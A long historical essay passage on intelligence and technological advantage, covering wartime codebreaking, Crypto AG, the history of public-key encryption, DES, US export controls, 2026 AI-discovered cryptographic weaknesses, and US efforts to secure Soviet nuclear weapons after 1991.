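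Britain's most durable gain was probably its partnership with the United States. In May 1943 Bletchley and the US War Department agreed to exchange everything they learned about the military ciphers of Germany, Italy and Japan. A peacetime agreement followed in 1946 and later included Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By sharing a temporary advantage, Britain gained lasting access to the intelligence of a much richer ally.

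### Crypto AG

The United States and West Germany later kept such an advantage for decades. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries over its history. The company rigged many of the machines so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages. The Germans sold their share in 1993, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in 2020, using the two agencies' internal histories.

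Bletchley had to break whatever cipher the Germans introduced next, but Crypto AG's owners could weaken each new model before customers bought it. A suspicious government might therefore replace one compromised machine with another. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines had exposed its messages, but a company representative persuaded it that only an old voice scrambler was unsafe, and it kept buying from Crypto AG. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so the operation did not give access to the two most important targets of American intelligence.

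The owners still had to be careful about using what they learned. In April 1986 a bomb killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman at a nightclub in West Berlin. President Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin. Iran, which used the same company's machines, became suspicious and in 1992 arrested one of the company's salesmen, who knew nothing about the CIA. The operation survived. But no war was about to end and make future intelligence less valuable, so the rule called for more restraint than in 1945. The operation eventually lost much of its value as strong ciphers became publicly available.

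### The disclosure dilemma

Reagan faced what the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call a disclosure dilemma. A government may have secret evidence that another country is breaking international rules, and publishing it could win support for a response. But publication may also reveal how the government got the evidence. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) argues that an international organisation can help if it can receive, check and act on intelligence without making it public.

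Carnegie and Carson's main case is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. In the early 1990s it became more willing to use intelligence from member states and better at protecting it. In February 1993 American officials showed the agency's board satellite photographs of suspected nuclear sites in North Korea. Carnegie and Carson compiled data on such disclosures and on countries that had tried to develop nuclear weapons, and found that stronger protection led to more intelligence sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

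Under the exposure rule, a discreet agency lowers Δp while preserving much of the gain. The evidence on facilities is harder to accept than the evidence on sharing, because the end of the Cold War and the defeat of Iraq in 1991 changed many governments' nuclear plans at about the same time. Carnegie and Carson also recognise a political drawback. Countries with the best intelligence can choose which violations the agency hears about, and the accused country may never see the evidence against it.

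## How governments lost their lead in cryptography

For most of the twentieth century, governments employed nearly everyone who could design or break strong ciphers. The main agencies in Britain and the United States were GCHQ, the successor to Bletchley Park, and the National Security Agency (NSA). Governments could protect their messages well, but most other people could not. By 2000 almost anyone with a computer could use strong encryption, which also made rigged machines such as Crypto AG's less valuable.

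### Secret keys and public keys

In secret-key encryption, the sender and the recipient share a key, a string of digits that controls how the cipher scrambles a message. Enigma worked this way, and so do the fast ciphers that protect most internet traffic. The difficulty is getting the key to the recipient safely. An army with thousands of radios has to deliver and guard huge numbers of keys, and two strangers have no safe way to share a key in the first place.

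Public-key encryption solves this problem. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* explains that anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. A related method, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, lets two people agree on a secret number even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send.

Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree to use the number 3 and to keep only the remainder after dividing by 17.

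1. Alice secretly chooses 6. She calculates 3^6 = 729, which leaves a remainder of 15, and sends Bob 15.
2. Bob secretly chooses 7. He calculates 3^7 = 2,187, which leaves 11, and sends Alice 11.
3. Alice raises 11 to the power 6 and gets a remainder of 8.
4. Bob raises 15 to the power 7 and also gets 8.

Both now have 8, the remainder when 3^42 is divided by 17, and can use it as a key. The eavesdropper knows 3, 17, 15 and 11, but not 6 or 7. With numbers this small, she could try every power. Real systems may replace 17 with a number more than 600 digits long, so she would need a mathematical shortcut.

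### GCHQ's secret discovery

James Ellis of GCHQ thought of public-key encryption first. In the 1960s he assumed, like everyone else, that two people needed to share a secret before they could communicate securely. Then he read a wartime report from Bell Telephone about a phone line on which the recipient adds noise to hide the caller's voice, then subtracts the noise. The caller needs no secret because the recipient takes part in the encryption. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and he proved within minutes that it could.

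His proof relied on look-up tables far too large to build, and he did not know enough number theory to find a practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. Decrypting the message requires the two primes, which are very hard to recover from the product. Malcolm Williamson soon proposed a scheme based on raising numbers to powers, and later simplified it into the method that Alice and Bob used.

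| Idea | Inside GCHQ | In public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A practical method using prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| A practical method using powers | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |

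It is not clear what GCHQ gained from this lead. Ellis deliberately left out any applications. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that the agency hesitated to use the discovery because it was unsure the method was secure. That was a sensible worry about a new kind of cipher, but secrecy limited how many people could test it. Academics in the United States rediscovered the methods, patented them and got the credit.

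Ellis thought secrecy was normal in his profession because a cipher is most valuable when opponents know least about it. In 1982 the American cryptographer Whitfield Diffie took him to a pub and asked how he had invented the idea. Ellis replied, "that is what you did". GCHQ published the story in December 1997, a month after Ellis died, and Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

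### NSA and the Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified computer data. IBM submitted one the following year, and the bureau adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES is a secret-key cipher that scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Its security depends heavily on eight look-up tables called S-boxes. IBM did not explain how it had chosen them, so many people suspected that they contained a secret weakness that the NSA could exploit.

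The tables in DES, called S-boxes, made it stronger. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) reveals that he and the other IBM designers knew by 1974 about an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target encrypt pairs of messages with a known difference, then looks for patterns in how the results differ. IBM chose the S-boxes to disrupt those patterns. After talks with NSA, it kept its reasons secret because they would have revealed the attack and weakened the American lead over other countries.

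Academics did not publish the attack until 1990, so the secret had lasted about 16 years, much longer than GCHQ's. Biham and Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers who had rediscovered the attack, noted in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that IBM's team had known about it. Their best attack on DES was impractical because it needed the target to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of messages chosen by the attacker. But in 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack that worked better against DES, so the designers had prepared less well for that one.

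NSA played a smaller part in the design than its critics feared. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that the agency had helped indirectly with the S-boxes and had not tampered with the cipher. However, the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough.

A DES key has 56 bits, which gives about 72 quadrillion possible keys. According to an internal NSA history declassified decades later, NSA had wanted to reduce IBM's 64-bit key to 48 bits, and 56 was a compromise. Removing one bit halves the work of trying every key, so going from 64 bits to 56 cut that work by a factor of 256. If the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every 18 months, the shorter key took about 12 years off the cipher's useful life.

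Some participants in a 1976 National Bureau of Standards (NBS) workshop thought the DES key was too short. Estimates of the cost of trying every key varied widely. The textbook chapter *Breaking DES* gives an estimate from 1977.

| Source | Cost of the machine | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| Most workshop participants, 1976 | $10 million to $12 million | 6 months to 10 years |
| One participant, forecasting for 1990 | $72 million | 1 day |
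| Diffie and Hellman, 1977 | $20 million | About 1 day |
| Machine built in 1998 | Less than $250,000 | About 9 days |

Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years. As far as the public knows, they were right. But DES remained the standard for more than twenty years, and a rich government could have secretly built a machine to break it much earlier.

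A strong design with a short key would have suited NSA if it wanted DES to resist everyone except the best-funded codebreakers. That motive is plausible but hard to prove. NSA recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring money, which would have been reckless if it had expected foreign governments to break the cipher soon.

### Attempts to control research

Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, described the general idea of public-key encryption in June 1976. On 15 October an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, concluded in a memo that it was no longer secret. The two men's *New Directions in Cryptography* presented a practical method for key exchange the following month. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology circulated their version of Cocks's scheme, now called RSA after their initials. Robert Kibler, an NSA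 mathematician, predicted in 1979 that the agency's technical advantage "will certainly be eroded".

The US government had no law written for public research on cryptography. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the main professional body for electrical engineers that its members' papers on cryptography might break export regulations. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, but that the vagueness of the rules was bad for research. At a conference that October, Hellman presented papers on behalf of his students because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend than a student.

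In 1978 the US government tried using secrecy orders, which can forbid inventors to discuss something they want to patent. One order covered a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and another covered a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle. The inventors complained publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months. Secrecy orders could not have kept RSA secret, since its inventors had distributed the method before applying for an American patent.

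NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then asked for voluntary cooperation. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers send papers to NSA before publication but remain free to ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many researchers took part, and NSA seldom asked for changes. The system may have kept a few results quiet, but it did not cover foreigners or Americans who refused to join. NSA also reviewed applications for research grants, though the Senate committee found that this had not made the National Science Foundation less willing to fund good work.

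### Export controls, PGP and the Clipper chip

Export controls worked better than controls on research because they applied to products. American law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 the government readily approved exports of ordinary software with 40-bit keys, which can be searched 65,536 times faster than DES keys. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to decrypt a message from the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days. Some Americans also used the weak version because the strong one was harder to obtain.

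Individuals could ignore the limits more easily than companies could. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave anyone with a personal computer strong public-key encryption, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated Zimmermann for about three years as a possible arms exporter, but dropped the case in January 1996. By then MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, which people could legally take abroad and scan into a computer.

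In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. It would give telephones strong encryption, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. With legal authority, the police could combine the halves and listen to a call. Each message carried a block of data that identified the chip and contained an encrypted copy of the key for that conversation. The receiving chip checked the block before it would decrypt anything.

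Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in this check in 1994. The check used only 16 bits, so a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average. The encryption would then work normally, but the block would be useless to the police. The delay made this impractical for phone calls but not for stored messages. Clipper's more basic problem was commercial, because few foreign customers wanted a telephone that the American government could listen to, and anyone who wanted to avoid the police could use PGP instead.

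Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, challenged the export rules in court. He wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government told him he needed a licence. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that computer code was speech protected by the Constitution, and an appeals panel upheld the decision in May 1999. The appeals court then agreed to hear the case again, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing, which left the constitutional question unresolved.

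By then the rules were also hard to defend technically. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Bernstein, used its $250,000 machine to find a DES key in 56 hours. Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and in January 2000 the government allowed them to export most strong encryption products after a single technical review. Later that year it chose a replacement for DES through an open international competition. Two Belgian cryptographers had designed the winner, now known as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

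### Whether control was worth the cost

Controls on research were probably bound to fail. Public-key encryption needed no rare material or large factory, and academics rediscovered it without a leak from GCHQ. Keeping it secret for longer would have required stopping people in many countries from working on a problem that computer networks had made commercially important.

The effect of export controls is harder to judge. They did not keep strong encryption from determined users, but most people used whatever encryption came with their software. By keeping that encryption weak through most of the 1990s, the United States probably kept many foreign messages readable for several extra years. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how useful those messages were. Bomgardner, writing for NSA's own history centre, says that the agency continued to succeed in its mission after public-key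 encryption spread. If so, either the delay gave NSA time to adapt or the loss of control was less harmful than it had feared.

The harm from weaker public security is also uncertain, because a victim may never learn that someone has read a message. Thieves usually find it easier to exploit faulty software or careless people than to break even a mediocre cipher. But in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the short keys that American export rules had once required. A National Research Council committee had concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The controls may have been worthwhile for intelligence in the early 1990s, but there was little case for keeping them until 2000.

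NSA also secretly weakened some encryption. The documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that it had been putting backdoors into hardware and standards (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). The best-known example is a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, approved it in 2006. A year later two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants might also hold a secret number that let them predict its output. NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

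Only someone with the secret number can use such a backdoor, which makes it seem safer than a short key, but an intruder can replace the constant it depends on. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and outside researchers discovered that someone had replaced one of these constants, probably to gain the same kind of access. Secret weakening also made people suspicious of good advice from the NSA. The agency had approved S-boxes for DES that did protect users, but after 2013 it was much harder to believe that it would do so again.

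### The cryptographic disclosures of 2026

In 2026 AI companies began to find weaknesses that expert reviewers had missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, effectively halved its key strength after about 60 hours of work costing roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

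Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in July. Publication was easy to justify because HAWK was not in use, and the purpose of a public competition is to find faults in the candidates. Outsiders could also check the attack by running its code. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green contrasts this with subtler results. One was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES. Claude found it in a week, but two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct.

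Anthropic asked in the July article what researchers should do if a model found a practical attack on encryption already in use. On 2 December, NSA and two other US government bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. Eight large technology companies supported the faster switch. A mathematician quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) called such a warning from NSA "quite rare".

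In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to publish and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

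The recommended replacements are post-quantum standards, which rely on mathematical problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers. According to the joint statement, the new weaknesses do not affect these standards. Governments and companies had started adopting them before the discoveries, because a large quantum computer could break most older public-key encryption. Green, quoted in July by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, unless it also defeated the mathematics behind the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

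IBM made a similar choice in 1974 when it kept differential cryptanalysis secret after consulting NSA. But IBM could build the protection into DES before anyone used it, so its customers were safe without knowing about the attack. In 2026 millions of organisations have to replace something they already use, and they will not hurry without a warning. Adversaries can infer from the warning that there is something to find. Within days, outside experts were using the details of NSA's guidance to guess which algorithms were involved.

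Nobody knows how long the companies' secret will last. GCHQ's discoveries stayed ahead of public research for about three to six years, and IBM's for 16, but those leads depended on how fast human mathematicians worked. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within recent months. They have not said whether they found the same ones, but the timing suggests that a third laboratory could also find some. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself, arguing that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to a few laboratories or one country. Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

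Some information would remain exposed even after a fast transition. NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, in a passage quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple rule for the same problem with quantum computers. Let x be the number of years for which information must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until an adversary can break it. Some of the information is at risk if

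x + y > z

A hospital that needs one year to replace its encryption and must keep records private for 20 years is safe only if adversaries cannot break the old encryption for 21 years. Withholding the method of breaking it may delay adversaries, and a faster transition shortens the time the hospital relies on the old encryption. Neither can protect a message for long if an adversary has already copied it and the method gets out.

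Secrecy also makes the transition harder to manage. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption in general, but still advised businesses to move quickly. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of older public-key encryption. Soghoian fears that a hurried upgrade without clear information could be expensive and disrupt important systems. He points out that the public cannot tell whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. If it did, it denied everyone else years to make the change more carefully.

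## American primacy after the Cold War and the securing of Soviet weapons

The Soviet Union, the only military equal of the United States, lost its hold on Eastern Europe in 1989 and broke up into fifteen states at the end of 1991. This left the United States with the broadest advantage any country had held since 1945. It helped Russia and its neighbours secure or destroy much of the Soviet arsenal. It also enlarged NATO, offered Russia loans, and joined Russia in a promise to Ukraine that Russia later broke. People still disagree about whether the United States could have done better.

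### How long American primacy would last

The columnist Krauthammer (1990) gave the period its name in *The Unipolar Moment*. Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one state has no equal. Krauthammer thought the United States was the only country that could play a decisive part in any conflict it chose to enter. He expected equals to emerge in "perhaps another generation or so", and the moment to last three or four decades, or about one if Americans ruined their own economy. He did not think foreign commitments would ruin the economy, since defence took 5.4 per cent of national income, little more than half the share under President Kennedy.

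Many people expected American primacy to end sooner than it did. The journalist Fareed Zakaria writes that policymakers in the early 1990s assumed unipolarity was about to end and welcomed this. Paul Tsongas, a presidential candidate in 1992, kept telling voters that Japan and Germany had won the Cold War.

Instead, the American lead grew. Brooks and Wohlforth write that Russia's economy and armed forces kept declining and Japan stagnated, while the United States had one of its longest and strongest economic expansions. According to an article in the quarterly VQR, the United States accounted for about 80 per cent of the world's military research. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. He pointed to the size of the American lead and noted that a country that tried to catch up would alarm its own neighbours first. He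 thought the main danger was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

China's rise has made Krauthammer's longer estimate look reasonable, and Wohlforth was right that no strong alliance would soon form against the United States. But the opportunity to secure Soviet weapons did not last as long as American primacy, because it depended on a Russian government that wanted help and was too poor to do without it.

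### Nuclear weapons in four new states

When the Soviet Union broke up, its long-range, or strategic, nuclear weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. A secret CIA count from September 1991, published in *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016), listed 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia. The breakup left Ukraine with the third-largest nuclear force in the world. There were also thousands of short-range weapons, including artillery shells and land mines, which were smaller and easier to steal.

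In December 1991 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said on television that if the Soviets had 25,000 to 30,000 nuclear weapons and kept control of 99 per cent of them, they could still lose 250. As far as anyone knows, they lost none. Cheney's figure was a hypothetical calculation, but Blanton and Savranskaya call it a prediction and give American aid much of the credit for the better outcome. Nobody knows how many weapons would have gone missing without the aid.

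The nuclear material was probably in more danger than the finished weapons. The Soviet Union had relied on closed cities and secret police to keep thieves away, so many sites lacked the fences, alarms and accounting systems that were normal in the United States. The police state had since weakened, and the people who worked with the material were not getting their wages. In July 1994 the American embassy in Moscow reported in a cable that staff at the two main weapons laboratories had gone three months without pay (National Security Archive, 2014).

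### The withdrawals of short-range weapons

President George H. W. Bush dealt with the short-range weapons first. On 27 September 1991, five weeks after hardliners had tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, he announced that the United States would give up most of its own and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, an American military study had already recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells as expensive and largely obsolete. Civilian officials under Paul Wolfowitz at the Pentagon strongly opposed this, but the attempted coup convinced Bush that Soviet instability was a serious threat.

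According to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2018), the United States brought home about 1,000 artillery shells and 700 short-range missile warheads from Europe, and destroyed them along with another 400 that were already in the country. It removed all nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines and destroyed about half of the navy's short-range stock.

Gorbachev replied on 5 October, just as an American team arrived in Moscow to persuade him. He promised to destroy all nuclear artillery shells, land mines and warheads for short-range missiles. CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) estimated that his pledges would eliminate almost 75 per cent of Soviet short-range warheads. Koch thinks the promise to destroy the weapons made the other republics more willing to hand them over, since they did not want to add to Russia's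 arsenal. By May 1992 all the short-range weapons were back in Russia.

No treaty or inspections covered the cuts. Bush meant to carry out most of the American ones whatever Gorbachev did, which avoided the argument about who should go first that had troubled the Baruch Plan. Between December 1990 and December 1994 the American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979, the largest cut in so short a time in the country's history.

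Without inspectors, however, the United States could not tell how much Russia had destroyed. Russian progress reports became less informative and then stopped, and several Russian officials have since denied that the promises still apply. The "central storage" Gorbachev promised for some weapons seems to have meant that a different branch of the Defence Ministry would guard them, not that they would move far from their bases. Russia is thought to have kept between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads, several times as many as the United States. The officials Koch interviewed still considered the initiatives a success. Koch, who worked on Bush's National Security Council staff, may be inclined to agree, but the weapons did leave the republics before anyone lost track of them.

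### How Nunn and Lugar won the money

Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, met Gorbachev in Moscow shortly after the coup and came home convinced that the Soviet government needed help to keep control of its weapons. With Representative Les Aspin, he proposed spending part of the defence budget on such help and on humanitarian aid. According to *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), they had to withdraw the plan because the White House gave it little support and many members of Congress saw it as charity for an old enemy.

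A few weeks later Nunn tried again with a Republican partner, Senator Richard Lugar. By then they had a study of the Soviet arsenal by Ashton Carter of Harvard and his colleagues, funded by the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations. Carter briefed Nunn and Lugar and then a larger group of senators, and several who had opposed the first plan changed their minds. The Senate passed the new plan by 86 votes to 8, and Bush signed it on 12 December 1991, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. Soskis thinks Nunn might have got a similar law through without the study, but almost certainly not as quickly.

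U.S. Congress' *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* (1991) provided no new money but let the president move up to $400 million from other defence accounts, just over 0.1 per cent of the defence budget. Before a country could receive help, the president had to certify that it was committed to six conditions, including spending its own money on destroying weapons, letting Americans verify the destruction and respecting human rights. The law also favoured American technology and technicians.

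These terms made the aid easier to defend in Congress, but it was still slow. GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) found that most of the $400 million was still not tied to specific projects in July 1992. By then the Russian army had already brought the short-range weapons home. American money can't have contributed much to that, though it became important for the missiles, bombers and submarines.

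### Removing the warheads and missiles

The programme became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction. Former Soviet troops took the warheads off the missiles and sent them to Russia by rail, partly in wagons and containers the United States had provided or improved. Contractors then cut up missiles, bombers and submarines and blew up the silos. Small gestures helped too. In October 1996 an American general asked for $5,000 to pay for lunch, dinner and souvenirs when a Ukrainian missile division dismantled an SS-19.

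| Country | Strategic warheads in 1991 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Last warhead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | More than 1,900 | 1994 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | More than 1,000 | 1994 | April 1995 |
| Belarus | Fewer than 100 | 1993 | November 1996 |

The three countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. Ukraine was the hardest to persuade. In January 1993 an American official, Ivan Selin, warned that understandable actions on both sides could produce a crisis. Ukraine was holding out for compensation and security promises, Russia would not carry out its commitments until Ukraine ratified the treaties, and Russian statements about Crimea were making Ukrainians less willing to disarm.

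The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed in Moscow in January 1994 that Ukraine would give up the warheads and Russia would turn uranium from them into fuel for Ukrainian power plants. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that American aid helped pay for this conversion and for dismantling the missile sites.

DTRA, the Pentagon agency that ran the programme, published its totals in *Celebrating the 25th Anniversary of the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2016). They include more than 7,600 deactivated warheads, 3,600 destroyed missiles and launchers, 155 bombers, 33 submarines and over 4,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. A deactivated warhead has been removed from its missile or bomber, but Russia may have kept it.

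Arms control treaties already required Russia to destroy many of the missiles, and it could not have afforded to maintain them all. For these reasons, the Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* argued that the programme had achieved little. Critics also feared that Russia would spend the money it saved on new weapons. It may have done so, but Russia was so short of money in the 1990s that without help it would probably have left more old submarines and missiles to decay. The programme's effect on Ukraine and Kazakhstan is easier to defend, because they could have refused to give up their weapons and the aid helped persuade them.

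### Kazakhstan's uranium and American reactors

In September 1993 Vitalii Mette, the director of a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan, told the American diplomat Andy Weber that he had some enriched uranium. That December he passed Weber a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos." The Soviet Union had left the material behind after abandoning a type of submarine, and it was enough for about 20 bombs. Kassenova (2022), in *Project Sapphire*, reports that Washington asked urgently for more information and then did nothing for a month. Some officials wanted Russia to take the uranium back, because importing it would be a legal and practical nuisance, but Russia was not interested.

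A team of 31 Americans arrived in October 1994. They worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, and packed the uranium into 448 containers. The exact amount was 581 kilograms, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*. In November trucks took it to the airport at night over black ice, and transport aircraft flew it nonstop to Delaware. The United States paid the plant for the uranium and gave Kazakhstan medical supplies, computers and security equipment. The operation, known as Project Sapphire, was a clear success, but the uranium had stayed poorly guarded for fourteen months after Mette first mentioned it.

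Russia had far more of the same material. Its atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, revealed in 1993 that it had up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. That February the two governments agreed that Russia would sell the United States 500 tonnes from dismantled warheads as reactor fuel. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013) reports that Russia diluted the weapons uranium with uranium containing much less of the explosive isotope, turning each tonne into about 29 tonnes of fuel. An American company paid Russia for the enrichment work in the fuel and gave back an equal amount of natural uranium.

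The last shipment left St Petersburg in late 2013. NZ Herald puts the total at the equivalent of about 20,000 weapons, which works out at 25 kilograms each. For two decades this fuel met about a third of American reactors' enrichment needs. Centrus Energy's *Megatons to Megawatts* gives the programme's value as $8 billion, at no cost to taxpayers. Centrus succeeded the American company that bought the fuel, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the commercial basis was an advantage. Power companies wanted the fuel and Russia wanted the income, so the work did not depend on Congress approving foreign aid every year.

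Even so, Mikhailov complained in 1994 that the United States was taking advantage of Russia's weakness. The agreement also caused problems for the United States later. Cheap Russian supplies made it harder for American enrichment plants to compete, and the United States kept buying Russian fuel after the agreement ended. When Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, it had to allow exceptions until 2028.

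### What the programme missed

Biological weapons were the largest gap in the effort to secure Soviet weapons. The Soviet Union had secretly run an enormous programme in violation of a 1972 treaty. In September 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to its biological sites, but foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories. The effort went much better in Kazakhstan, where the United States helped dismantle a factory at Stepnogorsk that could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in wartime. Kassenova writes that after Project Sapphire, Kazakh officials told the Americans about unprotected collections of dangerous germs.

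Russian security officials distrusted the programme from the start. In March 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of foreign intelligence, warned President Boris Yeltsin that the Americans wanted a full inventory of Russian nuclear weapons to bring them under American control. He was wrong about the purpose, but an inventory would have been valuable to American war planners, as Stalin's government had feared in 1946. The United States paid more than $300 million for a fortified store at Mayak in the Urals. It was finished at the end of 2003 but stood empty until 2006 while the two countries argued about monitoring.

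Legal liability caused similar delays. American contractors did not want to pay for accidents at Russian sites, and Russia did not want to exempt them. This dispute delayed a 2000 agreement that each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, and Russia suspended the agreement in 2016. The Pentagon also wasted almost $100 million on a plant to destroy Russian rocket fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had already used the fuel to launch satellites.

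Securing loose nuclear material took longest. By early 2001, after almost ten years, the United States had installed complete or partial security systems for only about a third of the roughly 600 tonnes it thought at risk. Some had already been stolen. In 1992 an engineer at a Russian laboratory stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a little at a time, and in 1994 Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague. Neither amount was enough for a bomb, but nobody can be sure that the police found everything that was stolen.

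### The dispute over NATO and economic aid

Threat reduction was a small part of American policy, and many critics think the United States wasted its primacy when it came to larger questions. In 1997 George Kennan, the diplomat who had first proposed containing the Soviet Union, warned that enlarging NATO could be "the most fateful error" of American policy since the Cold War. He expected it to strengthen Russian nationalists and damage Russian democracy. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999, and seven more countries followed in 2004. The Russian parliament delayed the START II arms treaty partly in protest at the enlargement, and the treaty never took effect.

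Supporters of enlargement answer that these countries asked to join, had good reason to fear Russia, and might not get another chance once it recovered. This argument resembles the logic of institutional lock-in. Russia has since invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside NATO, but has not invaded a member. Membership probably protected Poland and the Baltic states. It is harder to know whether Russia would have attacked anyone if NATO had not expanded.

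Cooperation on nuclear weapons continued through both rounds of enlargement. Russia Matters points out that successive presidents in both countries supported it despite other disputes, and that President George W. Bush doubled its funding after the September 2001 attacks. Kennan's prediction of an early breakdown therefore does not fit this part of the record. NATO's 2008 declaration that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members is harder to defend. It alarmed Russia but set no date for membership, so it protected neither country.

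Others blame the United States for doing too little to help the Russian economy. In April 1992 the leading industrial countries announced $24 billion in support, but much of this was postponed debt and loans for buying Western goods. Russia never received a promised $6 billion fund to stabilise the rouble. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, who advised the Russian government, thought quick and generous aid could have reduced the inflation and hardship that discredited its reformers. Russian output fell by about 40 per cent during the 1990s.

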